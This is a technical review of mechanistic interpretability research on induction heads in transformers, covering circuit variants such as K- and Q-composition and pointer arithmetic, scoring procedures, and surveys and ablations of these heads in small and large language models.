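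Short convolutions are a more flexible way to supply the shift. They replace the value in each dimension of a vector with a learned weighted sum of that dimension's values at the last few positions. Mamba, a recurrent alternative to the transformer, typically uses four positions. Several models with simplified forms of attention apply short convolutions to their queries, keys and values. Each dimension has its own weights, so some dimensions of a key can describe the current token while others describe the one before it. Smeared keys can't separate the two, because each head has a single mixing weight for all its dimensions. A model with short convolutions on its keys can therefore perform induction without a previous-token head.

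## Can the same behaviour be wired in other ways?

In the circuits described so far, each position's key contains a record of the preceding token, whether from a previous-token head or from a shift built into the architecture. A model could also find B without such a record, by looking up where the current token last appeared and then attending to the position after it.

This version also needs two heads. The first is a duplicate-token head, which attends from the current token to its previous copies. It copies the position of an earlier copy, and the induction head uses that position to build its query (Q-composition). Elhage and colleagues call such operations pointer arithmetic, because the position works as an address that the model can add to.

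### Looking up a position and adding one

In the text from the earlier worked example, START A B C D A, positions are numbered from 1 to 6. At position 6, the model should predict B, which is at position 3.

1. The duplicate-token head compares the current token with earlier ones. It finds the other A at position 2.
2. It copies the position embedding of position 2 into the residual stream at position 6.
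3. The induction head builds its query from this embedding, and its QK circuit changes "position 2" into "position 3".
4. The induction head's keys are position embeddings, so the best match is at position 3.
5. The head copies the token there and raises the logit of B.

The induction head ends up attending to the same place as in the standard circuit, but almost everything before that is different:

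| | K-composition | Q-composition |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier head | Previous-token head | Duplicate-token head |
| Where it writes | At B (position 3) | At the second A (position 6) |
| What it writes | The token A | The position 2 |
| Induction head's query | "A" | "Position 3" |
| Key at B | "Preceded by A" | "Position 3" |
| Value at B | B | B |

With K-composition, the model labels every position in advance in case its predecessor comes up again. With Q-composition, it searches only when A reappears.

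The standard matching term was $\mathrm{Id} \otimes A^{\text{prev}} \otimes W$. Here the earlier head acts on the query side, so the term becomes $A^{\text{dup}} \otimes \mathrm{Id} \otimes W$, and $W$ compares positions instead of tokens:

$$s_{ki} = \Big(\sum_{j \le k} A^{\text{dup}}_{kj}\, p_j\Big)^{\top} W\, p_i$$

where $p_j$ is the embedding of position $j$. For induction, $p_j^{\top} W p_i$ must be largest when $i = j + 1$.

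One matrix can do this for every position if the embeddings lie on a circle. Suppose each position is 30 degrees further round than the last, so position 2 is at 60 degrees and position 3 at 90. Rotating any embedding by 30 degrees then gives the next one. If the induction head applies this rotation and multiplies the result by $\beta$, the score at position $i$ is

$$s_{6i} = \beta \cos\big(30^\circ \times (3 - i)\big)$$

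B scores $\beta$, but its neighbours score $0.87\beta$. The head therefore needs a $\beta$ of about 30 to put 97% of its attention on B, whereas matching one-hot tokens took a $\beta$ of 5.

Another problem is that the current token matches itself. If the duplicate-token head divides its attention equally between positions 2 and 6, it writes the average of their embeddings. On this circle the average points towards position 4, so the induction head attends to position 5 and predicts D. The duplicate-token head can avoid this with a positional term that reduces its attention to the current position.

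The error would also disappear if every position had its own independent direction. The average would then contain positions 2 and 6 separately, and moving each forward by one would give 3 and 7. Position 7 doesn't exist yet, so the only match would be at B. Embeddings that combine circles of many frequencies fall between these two cases.

### Which models can pass on a position?

The duplicate-token head can copy a position only if its values contain that position. GPT-2 meets this requirement because it adds a learned position embedding to the residual stream at the start.

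Many newer models don't add position information to the values that attention heads copy. Models such as Llama 3 and Gemma use rotary encoding, which *Round and Round We Go!* (2024) describes as one of the most widely adopted methods. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the position, but it leaves the values unchanged. The two-layer models of Elhage and colleagues had the same limitation because they added position embeddings only to the inputs of the query and key matrices.

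In a first layer of either kind, the value at an earlier A doesn't depend on that A's position. A duplicate-token head that attends only to copies of A therefore produces the same output whether the earlier copy was at position 2 or position 200, so the induction head can't use that output to locate the position it should attend to.

This is why the same-token heads in Redwood Research's causal scrubbing study could only add another copy of the current token.

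A set of exercises on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Elhage and colleagues published their work, makes the same point about rotary models and notes that these models use a previous-token head instead.

However, these encodings block only the direct route. In Wang and Sato's three-layer circuit, the first layer computes position numbers without any positional encodings. A duplicate-token head in the second layer could copy these numbers, and an induction head in the third could add one to them. Whether any trained model does this is an open question.

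### Does GPT-2 use pointer arithmetic?

Olsson and colleagues reported seeing evidence of this mechanism in GPT-2. They described it in only a few sentences and showed no weights or measurements, so their report is better read as an observation than an established result.

GPT-2 Small seems to have the necessary parts. The post *Duplicate token neurons in the first layer of GPT-2* identifies three first-layer heads that attend almost entirely to copies of the current token. In one of them, attention to these copies falls off exponentially with distance. Another post, *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, finds that the model's learned position embeddings form a helix. A head needs only a fixed rotation and a fixed step along the axis to move one position along a helix, much like moving around the circle in the example.

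But neither finding shows that an induction head in GPT-2 uses a position supplied by a duplicate-token head. The usual tests for induction heads can't show this either, because they check only where a head attends and what it copies, which are the same in both circuits. *Tooling and Automation*, a list of open problems in interpretability, includes finding an automatic way to tell the two kinds of induction head apart.

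One possible test is to replace the output of the duplicate-token heads with their output from a text where the earlier A was at position 20. An induction head that relies on pointer arithmetic should then attend to position 21, while one that relies on previous-token labels should still attend to B.

GPT-2 probably uses the standard circuit even if it also has some pointer-arithmetic heads. Song, Xu and Zhong found that its induction heads read from nearly the same directions that its previous-token heads write to.

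Small models can learn Q-composition when a task favours it. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) studied a two-layer model with one head per layer. The model was given a sentence that names two people and then repeats one of the names, and it had to supply the other name. The researchers subtracted the first head's output separately from the inputs to the second head's queries, values and keys. Accuracy fell by about 100% for queries, 93% for values and 27% for keys. Both heads relied heavily on position, so this model depended least on K-composition, unlike the standard induction circuit.

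### A model of human memory with the same structure

Pointer arithmetic also resembles an established theory of human memory. In free-recall experiments, people study a list of words and then recall them in any order. After recalling one word, they tend to recall another that was close to it on the list, more often a later word than an earlier one.

The contextual maintenance and retrieval model, or CMR, explains this with a context vector that changes gradually as each word arrives:

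$$c_i = \rho\, c_{i-1} + \beta\, c_i^{\text{in}}$$

Here $c_i^{\text{in}}$ is what the $i$-th word contributes, $\beta$ controls how fast the context changes, and $\rho$ keeps the vector's length at 1. The model stores the word at position $j+1$ with $c_j$, the context just before it.

When a person recalls the word from position $j$, that word brings back its stored context, $c_{j-1}$. Adding the word's own contribution gives a context close to $c_j$, which then retrieves the next word on the list.

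In *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, Ji-An, Zhou and colleagues rewrite these steps as a Q-composition circuit. The context vector serves as a position embedding. The duplicate-token head corresponds to looking up the recalled word's context, and the induction head to using that context to find the next word. The QK circuit advances the pointer by one in the transformer, whereas the word's own contribution advances it in CMR. CMR also uses linear attention, without a softmax.

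CMR's pointer is imprecise by design. For a list of unrelated words, neighbouring contexts have a similarity of $\rho = \sqrt{1 - \beta^2}$. With $\beta = 0.7$, the similarity is 0.71 for neighbouring contexts and 0.51 for contexts two positions apart, so the model sometimes skips a word, as people do. With $\beta = 1$, neighbouring contexts have nothing in common and the model recalls the list in strict order.

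The researchers then compared CMR with attention heads in 12 trained models, including GPT-2, several Pythia models and Llama 3 8B. They showed each model 100 common tokens in random order, twice. For each head, they measured the average attention score at the earlier copy of the current token and at up to five positions on either side. An ideal induction head's scores would peak one position after the earlier copy. They fitted CMR to each head's scores and compared its error with that of a bell curve with the same number of adjustable parameters.

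For the 20 strongest induction heads, the average error was 0.11 for CMR and 1.0 for the bell curve. For the top 200, the averages were 0.12 and 0.97. The bell curve's errors are puzzlingly high. The error measure divides by the variance of the scores, so a flat line would apparently also get about 1.0. A narrow bell curve centred one position after the earlier copy should fit a sharp induction head much better than that, so the fitting procedure may have worked poorly.

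These measurements don't show how the heads are wired. A previous-token head that spreads some of its attention to nearby tokens could give an ordinary induction head a similar profile. Llama 3 also uses rotary encoding, which blocks the direct route for pointer arithmetic, so a good CMR fit in that model is a reason to doubt that CMR-like attention implies CMR-like wiring. Ji-An and colleagues say it is unclear whether CMR describes the mechanism in larger transformers.

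They also ablated the 10% of heads that CMR fitted best, and measured how much better each model predicted the 500th token of a natural text than the 50th. In most of the models, this advantage shrank more than when they ablated the same number of random heads. Some of the best-fitting heads were probably ordinary induction heads, though, so this result doesn't distinguish the two kinds of wiring either.

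### Why V-composition is not enough

One could also try to build an induction head that uses no composition in its queries or keys and takes only its values from an earlier head. At the second A, the head could easily find the first A by comparing token embeddings. It would then need to copy from the first A's position the information that B follows.

In a causal model, this information can't be there. If the first A is at position $m$, the first layer's contribution at that position is

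$$\sum_h \sum_{j \le m} A^h_{mj}\, W^h_{OV}\, x_j$$

and B is at position $m+1$, which the sum doesn't include. Adding more layers doesn't help, since every layer has the same restriction.

The induction head could instead attend to a position after the first A, where B is available. But without K- or Q-composition, its attention score can't identify the token that came just after A, just as in a one-layer model.

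If the second head attends equally to every position, the model can't work out afterwards which token followed which. Compare START A B C D A with START A D C B A, where the correct answers are B and D respectively. Suppose a previous-token head has labelled every position, and the second head averages all the tokens and labels. Both texts contain the same tokens and the same labels in a different order, so the two averages are identical and can't be used to determine which token followed A.

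An MLP between the layers could avoid this by giving each pair of neighbouring tokens its own feature, but it would need as many features as there are entries in the table of word pairs that induction is supposed to replace.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024) credits Elhage and colleagues with showing that V-composition is one of two ways to learn induction heads. This looks like a mistake, because Olsson and colleagues, many of whom also worked with Elhage, describe the second mechanism as Q-composition. The 2024 study's model, which learned to find paths through trees, used K-composition.

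### What virtual attention heads can do

V-composition is still useful for moving information in stages. Two heads connected this way act like a single virtual attention head with attention pattern $A^2A^1$. For example, two previous-token heads in successive layers can combine to copy the token from two positions back. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend to the previous token but not heads that attend two back, and suggested that virtual heads might make dedicated two-back heads unnecessary. Similarly, a head that finds the previous clause and another that finds a clause's subject could combine to find the subject of the previous clause.

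Virtual heads also far outnumber real ones. GPT-2 Small has 144 real heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers, but 9,504 virtual heads even if we count only those made from two heads. Each could have a tiny effect while their combined effect is large, so examining them one at a time might miss their importance.

Elhage and colleagues therefore devised a way to ablate all of them at once in their two-layer model:

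1. Run the model normally and save every attention pattern.
2. Run it again with those patterns fixed, but add nothing from the heads to the residual stream. Save what each head would have added. Only the current token's embedding now reaches the output, so the loss shows how well the model predicts from word pairs alone.
3. Run it with the same patterns, and add the outputs saved in step 2. Each head contributes, but none reads what another wrote. Save the new outputs.
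4. Run it once more, adding the outputs saved in step 3. These include what second-layer heads read from first-layer heads, so the virtual heads are now active.

The difference in loss between steps 3 and 4 measures the total effect of V-composition. This effect was fairly small, and most of the contribution from individual heads came from the second layer, where the induction heads are. Every run used the original attention patterns, which kept the effects of K- and Q-composition on them intact.

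This was one small model, and Elhage and colleagues expected virtual heads to matter more in larger ones. V-composition contributed much more in Singh and colleagues' handwritten-character model, but the induction heads there still relied on previous-token heads to find the right position.

### Filling a gap from both sides

If a model can look ahead, the position of the first A can contain information about the B that follows it. Masked diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masked positions over several rounds, can look ahead because each position can attend to those on both sides.

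But a masked token can't supply the query, so these models first have to bring information about the neighbouring tokens to the mask.

In *Induction in Both Directions* (July 2026), Catruna and Radoi trained attention-only models of this kind, and left-to-right models for comparison. They trained three models of each kind at each depth from one to three layers, with 16 heads per layer, all on the same web text.

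They tested the models on 256 random tokens followed by an exact copy, and masked some tokens in one of the copies. The score was the increase in the log probability of the correct token compared with a text that didn't repeat. One-layer models scored close to zero. Two-layer diffusion models scored 4.13 when the unmasked copy came first, so the repetition made the correct token about 60 times more likely on geometric average. They scored 4.07 when the unmasked copy came second.

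#### Two pathways

To find the circuit, Catruna and Radoi removed the rescaling step before each layer and briefly retrained the models. The two-layer models became slightly worse at induction, with an average score of 3.67. The researchers then ablated first-layer heads one at a time by replacing their outputs with averages from texts that didn't repeat.

In every model, one first-layer head attended from the mask to the token on its left, and another to the token on its right. A group of second-layer heads attended from the mask to the matching answer in the other copy.

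| Range across three models | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|
| Score when the unmasked copy comes first | 3.54–3.88 | 4.51–4.73 |
| Score when it comes second | 3.70–3.84 | 4.48–4.85 |
| Drop without the main previous-token head | 2.07–2.47 | 3.00–3.30 |
| Drop without the main next-token head | 1.62–2.11 | 2.16–3.30 |
| Induction heads in the second layer | 4 | 4–5 |
| Their attention to the correct answer | 25–56% | 44–70% |

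The two drops can add up to more than the whole score because both ablations interfere with the same copying step.

The weights show how the induction heads combine Q- and K-composition. For a mask at position $i$ and a possible answer at position $j$, the main matching terms are

$$t_{i-1}^{\top} W\, t_{j-1} \qquad \text{and} \qquad t_{i+1}^{\top} W'\, t_{j+1}$$

where some induction heads mainly use the left-hand term and others the right-hand one. These terms added between 2.7 and 8.3 to the attention score, while every other term stayed below 2.4. Unlike in pointer arithmetic, the query contains a neighbouring token, not a position.

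Catruna and Radoi also made the two pathways compete. For the gap X [mask] Y, they supplied X A Q, which matches only on the left, and J B Y, which matches only on the right. The models gave A and B nearly equal probability. Removing the previous-token head shifted the prediction towards B, and removing the next-token head shifted it towards A.

This also helps rule out the V-composition circuit that a two-sided model could use in principle. In that circuit, an induction head would attend to the other X and copy a "followed by A" label from it. The next-token head would have to write this label, so removing that head should damage the left-hand match as well. The shift towards A suggests that the left-hand match still worked, as it should if the induction heads attend to A directly.

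#### Does seeing both sides make induction better?

The researchers next varied which neighbours of the mask were visible. When only the four tokens on the left were visible, two-layer diffusion models scored 2.23, well below the 3.46 of comparable left-to-right models. With four visible on each side, they scored 4.39, close to the sum of the scores for each side alone. The diffusion models' advantage therefore comes from the extra context, not from a better mechanism for using one side.

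The tokens nearest the mask matter most. The score was 2.28 when one token on each side of the mask matched the other copy and 4.29 when two on each side matched, but longer matches added almost nothing. Weaker first-layer heads that attend two positions away help to supply information about the second token on each side, but removing one of these heads reduced the score by only 0.4 to 0.7.

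## How are induction heads found in large language models?

In a two-layer attention-only model, researchers can find an induction head by examining how its weights connect to those of a previous-token head, but this is much harder in a large model. In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022) looked for induction heads in OPT-66B, a Meta language model with 64 layers of 72 heads each. In OPT-66B, more than 10 million pairs of heads could be connected through K-composition, compared with 144 in the two-layer model of Elhage and colleagues. OPT-66B also has MLPs, which can change what one head wrote before another reads it, so the two heads' weights don't describe the whole connection.

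Researchers usually identify induction heads in large models by their behaviour. They give the model a repeated sequence of random tokens, as Elhage and colleagues did with their small model, and look for heads that attend from each token to the one that followed it in an earlier copy.

### One name, two definitions

As a result, the term "induction head" has two definitions. The mechanistic definition is the two-head circuit that Elhage and colleagues read from the weights. The behavioural definition comes from Olsson and colleagues and covers any head with two properties on repeated random tokens:

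- **Prefix matching:** the head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.
- **Copying:** the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

Olsson and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2021 paper, admitted that its definition of induction heads had been "a bit vague". They had used the term for heads that showed a group of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together. For the 2022 paper, they needed a definition that also worked for models with MLPs.

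In *Some common confusion about induction heads*, Alexandre Variengien argues that people often confuse the two definitions of induction heads. Many texts introduce induction heads as a two-head circuit, then say they matter because they may account for most in-context learning (a model's use of earlier text to improve its later predictions). But researchers found the circuit by analysing the weights of toy models, while the claim about in-context learning is about heads that Olsson and colleagues selected by their behaviour. Variengien had met many people who wrongly believed that researchers had already worked out the mechanism in larger models, which he says the original papers don't claim.

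This criticism seems right, because the two-head circuit, pointer arithmetic and a longer chain of earlier heads could all produce high scores on random tokens. Even in Redwood Research's two-layer model, the two-head circuit recovered only 35% of the induction heads' effect. Variengien therefore thinks it far too optimistic to explain a head in layer 28 of a 10-billion-parameter model from its behaviour on random tokens. Nanda's glossary avoids the ambiguity by using "induction circuit" for the mechanism and "induction head" for the behaviour.

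Some later papers state which definition they use. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) call the heads they study behavioural induction heads, and say that confirming a true induction head would require checking its mechanism.

The two definitions do largely agree in small attention-only models, where Olsson and colleagues compared them. To measure copying from the weights, they calculated how strongly positive the eigenvalues of each head's OV circuit were. For prefix matching, they combined the head's K-composition terms with all the heads in earlier layers:

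$$W = \sum_{h} a_h\, W_E^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, W_{OV}^{h}\, W_E$$

Here $a_h$ is the average attention that the earlier head $h$ pays to the preceding token, so previous-token heads count the most. They then took the trace of $W$, the sum of its diagonal entries. Both measures correlated well with the behavioural scores.

This supports using the behavioural test to find the two-head circuit in small attention-only models. It doesn't show that high-scoring heads in large models depend on previous-token heads. Researchers have to test that by intervening on those models.

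### How to score a head

The procedure of Olsson and colleagues uses a separate text for each property:

1. Draw 25 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common ones in the vocabulary. Repeat the sequence four times and put a start token in front.
2. Run the model and save each head's attention pattern.
3. At each token after the first copy, add up the head's attention to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the same token. The average over these positions is the prefix-matching score.
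4. For copying, draw another 25 random tokens, but don't repeat them. Multiply the head's output by the unembedding matrix to find how much it directly adds to each logit.
5. Subtract the average logit and set any negative values to zero. Then calculate how much of the remaining increase, among the tokens in the text, goes to the token that the head attends to. Rescale this share to run from −1 to 1, which gives the copying score.
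6. Average both scores over ten examples.

For a sequence of $L$ tokens repeated four times, the prefix-matching score is

$$\frac{1}{3L} \sum_{i=L+1}^{4L} \;\; \sum_{\substack{j<i \\ t_j=t_i}} A_{i,\,j+1}$$

where $t_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $A_{i,j+1}$ is the attention from position $i$ to position $j+1$. (The formula leaves out the start token.)

The original description of this measurement could mislead anyone repeating it. It says to measure attention to the tokens that *preceded* the earlier occurrences, which contradicts the paper's own definition, and to average the attention entries. In the fourth copy, a head can divide its attention among three correct positions, so a literal average over all the entries would give even a perfect head only 0.5. Since Olsson and colleagues report a score of 0.94, they presumably added the entries for each attending token before averaging,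 as the pseudo-code of Bansal and colleagues does.

#### A small example

Suppose the random sequence is K R M, repeated once after a start token:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | START | K | R | M | K | R | M |
| Correct position to attend to | – | – | – | – | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Attention to that position | – | – | – | – | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

At the second K, the head should attend to the first R, and at the second R it should attend to the first M. At the second M, it should attend to position 5, because the second copy begins immediately after the first M. The prefix-matching score is the average of the three attention values, 0.8.

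For the copying test, suppose the new text is F G H, and at H the head attends mainly to G. Compared with the average logit, the head's output raises F by 1 and G by 4, and lowers H by 2. With the negative value set to zero, the increases total 5, and G's share is 4/5, or 0.8. Rescaling gives a copying score of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, so this head both matches and copies.

Another head could have the same attention but an output that raises F by 1 and H by 2 and lowers G by 3. Its prefix-matching score would still be 0.8, but its copying score would be −1 because none of the increase goes to G. This head attends to the right token but makes that token less likely, so it doesn't meet the behavioural definition of an induction head. A survey that measured only attention would still count it as one.

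### Sequence lengths and cut-offs

Later studies changed the length of the random sequence, the number of copies, and the rule for choosing heads. Bansal and colleagues used 100 sequences of different lengths because OPT-66B accepts up to 2,048 tokens. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) averaged over 1,000 sequences in each of 12 models. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) used much shorter sequences to study small Pythia models.

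The table also gives the approximate score of a head that attends equally to every position so far.

| Study | Random tokens per copy | Copies | Score with equal attention | How the researchers chose heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | 25 | 4 | 0.03 | High matching and copying scores, with no fixed cut-off |
| Bansal and colleagues | 25–223 | 4 | 0.004–0.03 | High matching and copying scores, with no fixed cut-off |
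| Crosbie and Shutova | 50 | 4 | 0.02 | Top 1% and top 3% for matching |
| Yin and Steinhardt | 50 | 2 | 0.01 | Top 2% for matching |
| Chen and colleagues | 8–20 | 2 | 0.03–0.08 | The strongest head for matching |
| *What Survives the Reset* | 128 | 2 | 0.005 | Matching score above 0.3 |

*What Survives the Reset* (November 2026) also sets a cut-off of 0.5 for previous-token heads, applied to their average attention to the preceding token. Both cut-offs are far above chance. A randomly initialised model in that study had a prefix-matching score of about 0.006.

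The 0.3 cut-off is arbitrary. Olsson and colleagues found that scores form a continuum, although a clear group of heads scores far above chance. The distinction was sharper in their small models than in their large ones, so the number of induction heads found in a large model probably depends more on the cut-off.

Sequence length also matters, because a match gets less attention in a longer text. The idealised head in the earlier worked example, with a matching strength of $\beta = 4$, gives the match an average attention of about 0.60 when 25 random tokens are repeated once, but only about 0.23 when 128 are. It would therefore pass a cut-off of 0.3 in the shorter test and fail it in the longer one.

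Ranking the heads avoids choosing a cut-off, but it fixes the number of heads in advance, so researchers can use it to find the strongest heads but not to count how many induction heads a model has. Taking the top 2%, for example, gives about 3 heads in GPT-2 Small and 24 in GPT-2 XL, regardless of how well they perform.

Copying scores are even harder to compare across papers. Bansal and colleagues apply a softmax to the head's logits before calculating the increases, and they don't rescale the result to run from −1 to 1. A copying score of 0.5 therefore means something different in their study than in Olsson and colleagues' study.

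### How many heads are there, and how deep?

Olsson and colleagues conducted the first large survey of induction heads, covering 34 models. Only six were ordinary language models of increasing size, from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. The others had one to six layers and included versions without MLPs, with smeared keys, or with different training data.

In the small attention-only models, the induction heads were in the last layer. In the models with MLPs and five or six layers, they were more often in the second-to-last layer. In the larger models, with 24 or 40 layers, most were in the first half of the network.

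In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Tom Lieberum reported applying their criterion to public models. He found likely induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, mostly from the middle layers onwards. His examples were head 20 in layer 21 of the 48-layer GPT-2 XL and head 0 in layer 12 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. When he gave the models the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* twice, almost every token in the second copy attended to the token that had followed it in the first. This confirms that these heads also perform induction on ordinary prose, at least when a whole passage repeats word for word.

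Nanda's *Induction Mosaic* covers about 40 open models, including small ones that he trained for interpretability research. Each model has a heat map in which every cell is a head, coloured by its average attention to the token after the earlier copy of the current token. The maps help find candidate induction heads in a particular model, but they don't measure copying.

In OPT-66B, Bansal and colleagues found a small set of heads with high prefix-matching scores, all in layer 31 or above. More heads had high copying scores, as one would expect if many heads copy tokens without searching for a repeated sequence. Most of these were in layer 41 or above. Only the few heads that scored highly on both measures were plausible induction heads.

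Because of this result, Crosbie and Shutova measured only prefix matching. They found that about 3% of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B, or roughly 30, scored at least 0.3. Some scored as high as 0.98, which means that almost all of their attention went to the right tokens. InternLM2-20B, an open model with 2,304 heads, also had heads with very high scores. In both models, the high-scoring heads were spread over various layers.

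Yin and Steinhardt studied seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B, ranging from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The top 2% of heads were generally in the early-middle layers. Chen and colleagues report that the strongest induction head in four small Pythia models was in the fourth of six layers in the 14-million-parameter model, the fifth of six in the 31-million and 70-million models, and the sixth of twelve in the 160-million model.

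In these surveys, only a small share of heads match strongly, but their depth varies. The heads in OPT-66B begin about halfway through the network, while most of those in Anthropic's two largest models are before that point. Differences in architecture and scoring may both contribute. A two-layer model can perform induction, so the basic circuit doesn't explain why larger models have these heads so far from the input.

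The position of an induction head can also change between training runs. *What Survives the Reset* describes three training runs of a 12-layer model, which began with the same random weights in the transformer layers but used different embeddings, tokenizers and data order. The three resulting models had 12 induction heads in total, an average of four out of 144 heads per model, or 2.8%. No two were in the same position. The similarity to the 3% in Llama-3-8B may be a coincidence, since the two tests used different sequence lengths.

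All of these models are much smaller or older than the leading models of late 2026. The largest, OPT-66B, dates from 2022. The surveys show that induction heads are common across several families of transformers, but the percentages may not hold for current models.

### Heads that match but don't copy

In their models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads like the second one in the small example, with high prefix-matching scores and negative copying scores. They called these "anti-copying prefix-search" heads and listed them among their unexplained findings. Such heads make it risky to identify induction heads from attention alone, especially in large models.

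A low copying score can also be misleading, because the test measures a head's direct effect on the logits but not its effect through later layers. For example, one head in the 13-billion-parameter model that also helps with translation scored 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying. Olsson and colleagues guessed that later layers needed to process its output further. By comparison, a head that mainly copied repeated text scored 0.75 for prefix matching and 0.89 for copying.

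Leaving out the start token can also cause errors. Without it to rest their attention on, some heads that matched prefixes in real text got unusually low scores in the random-token test. Olsson and colleagues included a start token in the matching test but left it out of the copying test by mistake. The pseudo-code of Bansal and colleagues doesn't add one to either test, so their scores may miss some heads for the same reason.

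### What the same heads do on ordinary text

Even a head that scores highly on both measures may often do something other than induction. Variengien compares the random-token test to studying an MLP neuron on one narrow kind of text, which could miss other patterns the neuron responds to. He suspects that some heads process ordinary text in complicated ways and use induction only when nothing else works, as with random tokens.

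His example is a task in which GPT-2 Small reads a sentence that mentions two names and repeats one, then has to supply the other. Four heads in the known circuit for this task rank in the top 10% for both matching and copying. Two of them, in layer 9, copy the missing name to the output. The other two, in layers 5 and 6, act through an intermediate group of heads to help steer the layer 9 heads away from the repeated name. The random-token scores put all four heads in the same category, although they do different things in this task.

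Yin and Steinhardt's results suggest a similar problem with "function vector" heads, whose outputs encode which task the examples in a prompt demonstrate. In seven of their 12 models, no head was in the top 2% for both function vector and induction scores, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15%. Yet in most models the function vector heads had higher induction scores than about 90 to 95% of all heads. Many of them would therefore count as induction heads under a generous cut-off, such as the top 10%.

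The test can also miss heads that use earlier text in other ways. In a discussion under *Some common confusion about induction heads*, a researcher described an experiment on GPT-2 Small that replaced the distant part of each head's input text with random text from elsewhere. For some heads, this greatly increased the loss even though they had low induction scores. It was unclear whether some of these heads performed a kind of induction that appears only on natural text or did something quite different.

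The scores are still useful, because a high score shows that a head can perform induction on tokens it has never seen together, which is a demanding test. But to find out how often the head does so in ordinary text, researchers have to examine it on ordinary text, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did when they found that one of their induction heads also parroted names.

### Is it enough to measure attention?

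Measuring attention alone is simpler, and Crosbie and Shutova argue that it is enough because matching is much more specific to induction heads than copying is. An experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that whether it is enough depends on what the measurement is for.

They wanted to know which training texts had strengthened a particular induction head. For each text $z$, they estimated how the head would change if the text counted slightly more in training:

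$$\text{influence}(z) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \mathcal{L}(z)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(z)$ is the model's loss on the text, $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss, and $f$ is a probe that measures how well the head performs induction. The gradients cover only the head's own weights. The standard probe added up the head's direct contribution to the logits of the correct tokens in repeated random sequences, so it measured both matching and copying.

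To test the ranking, the researchers retrained the model with extra copies of the most influential texts and checked how much the head improved. The effect was weaker when they repeated the experiment with texts selected by a probe that measured only attention.

This is because the gradient of $f$ with respect to the head's value and output weights is zero when $f$ measures only attention, so the method does not measure how much a text improves the head's copying. Chen and colleagues likewise concluded that the value and output weights matter for finding the texts that promote induction.

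However, the same study gives some support for using attention as a quick measure. Chen and colleagues built sequences in which A B C appears once and A B appears again later, so the model should predict C. They removed the strongest induction head in the 14-million-parameter model and measured how far the logit of C fell. This drop closely followed the head's prefix-matching score throughout training, including when the researchers added or removed influential texts.

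For that head, attention was a good guide to its effect on predictions. But the researchers had already chosen it as the model's strongest induction head, and the model was tiny, so the result doesn't rule out anti-copying heads in larger models. A sensible approach is to use attention to narrow thousands of heads to a few candidates, then measure copying or remove each candidate to see whether it raises the right token's logit.

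## Do large models use the same two-head circuit?

A head in a large model can pass the tests for matching and copying without working like the induction heads in Elhage and colleagues' two-layer model. If a large model uses the same circuit, three things should be true:

1. The model contains heads that perform induction.
2. Those heads depend on previous-token heads.
3. The dependence runs through the keys, so an induction head finds B by a record of the token before it.

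The evidence gets thinner further down this list, partly because each claim needs a more delicate experiment than the one before.

### Large models do contain induction heads

The surveys in the previous section already provide good evidence for the first claim, and later counts are consistent with them. *Solution or Skeleton?* (2026) tested three code-writing models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters on repeated random tokens. With a cut-off of 0.3, it identified 15 of 336 heads, 13 of 384 and 20 of 784 as induction heads, or between 2.6% and 4.5% of each model's heads.

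Models also rely on these heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) set the output of all induction heads to zero while models predicted artificial token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. A 3-billion-parameter model stayed above chance but became much worse. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

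But neither result shows how the heads find their match. To test the second claim, researchers have to remove the previous-token heads that supposedly give the induction heads labels.

### Removing the previous-token heads

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, tested this in three models: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion of them for each token. The test used 2,000 texts of 256 tokens each. In each text, a random pair A B appeared once among filler tokens, A appeared again later, and the model had to predict B.

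Xu removed every head that attended mainly to the preceding token and gave that token at least 100 times as much attention as a typical other position. In a text of this length, that is roughly a third or more of the head's attention.

| Model | Previous-token heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Accuracy after removing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 8 of 128 | 4.05% | 0.00% | 4.40% |
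| OLMo 1B | 9 of 256 | 1.00% | 0.00% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE | 8 of 256 | 4.80% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

The two-head account predicts this result. Removing three or four induction heads had a similar effect, reducing accuracy to 0.25%, 0.05% and 0% respectively. In Pythia, no head belonged to both groups, so the damage from removing previous-token heads can't come from accidentally removing the main induction heads. The groups partly overlapped in the other two models.

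The controls are less convincing. In OLMoE, removing random heads also cut accuracy, from 4.80% to 1.30%, so a large part of the damage there may have little to do with previous-token heads.

The control figures for all three models are also identical to those in Xu's experiment on induction heads, which removed fewer heads, mostly from different layers. A new set of random heads would be very unlikely to give the same three numbers, so Xu probably reused the earlier results. If so, the previous-token experiment has no control that removes the same number of heads from the same layers.

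This matters most for Pythia, where random removals have erratic effects. In a separate check, Xu removed nine random sets of heads, each matched to a larger group of induction heads. Accuracy ranged from 0.65%, nearly as low as after removing the previous-token heads, to 36.05%, about nine times the intact model's accuracy. Xu couldn't find a consistent explanation for the improvement.

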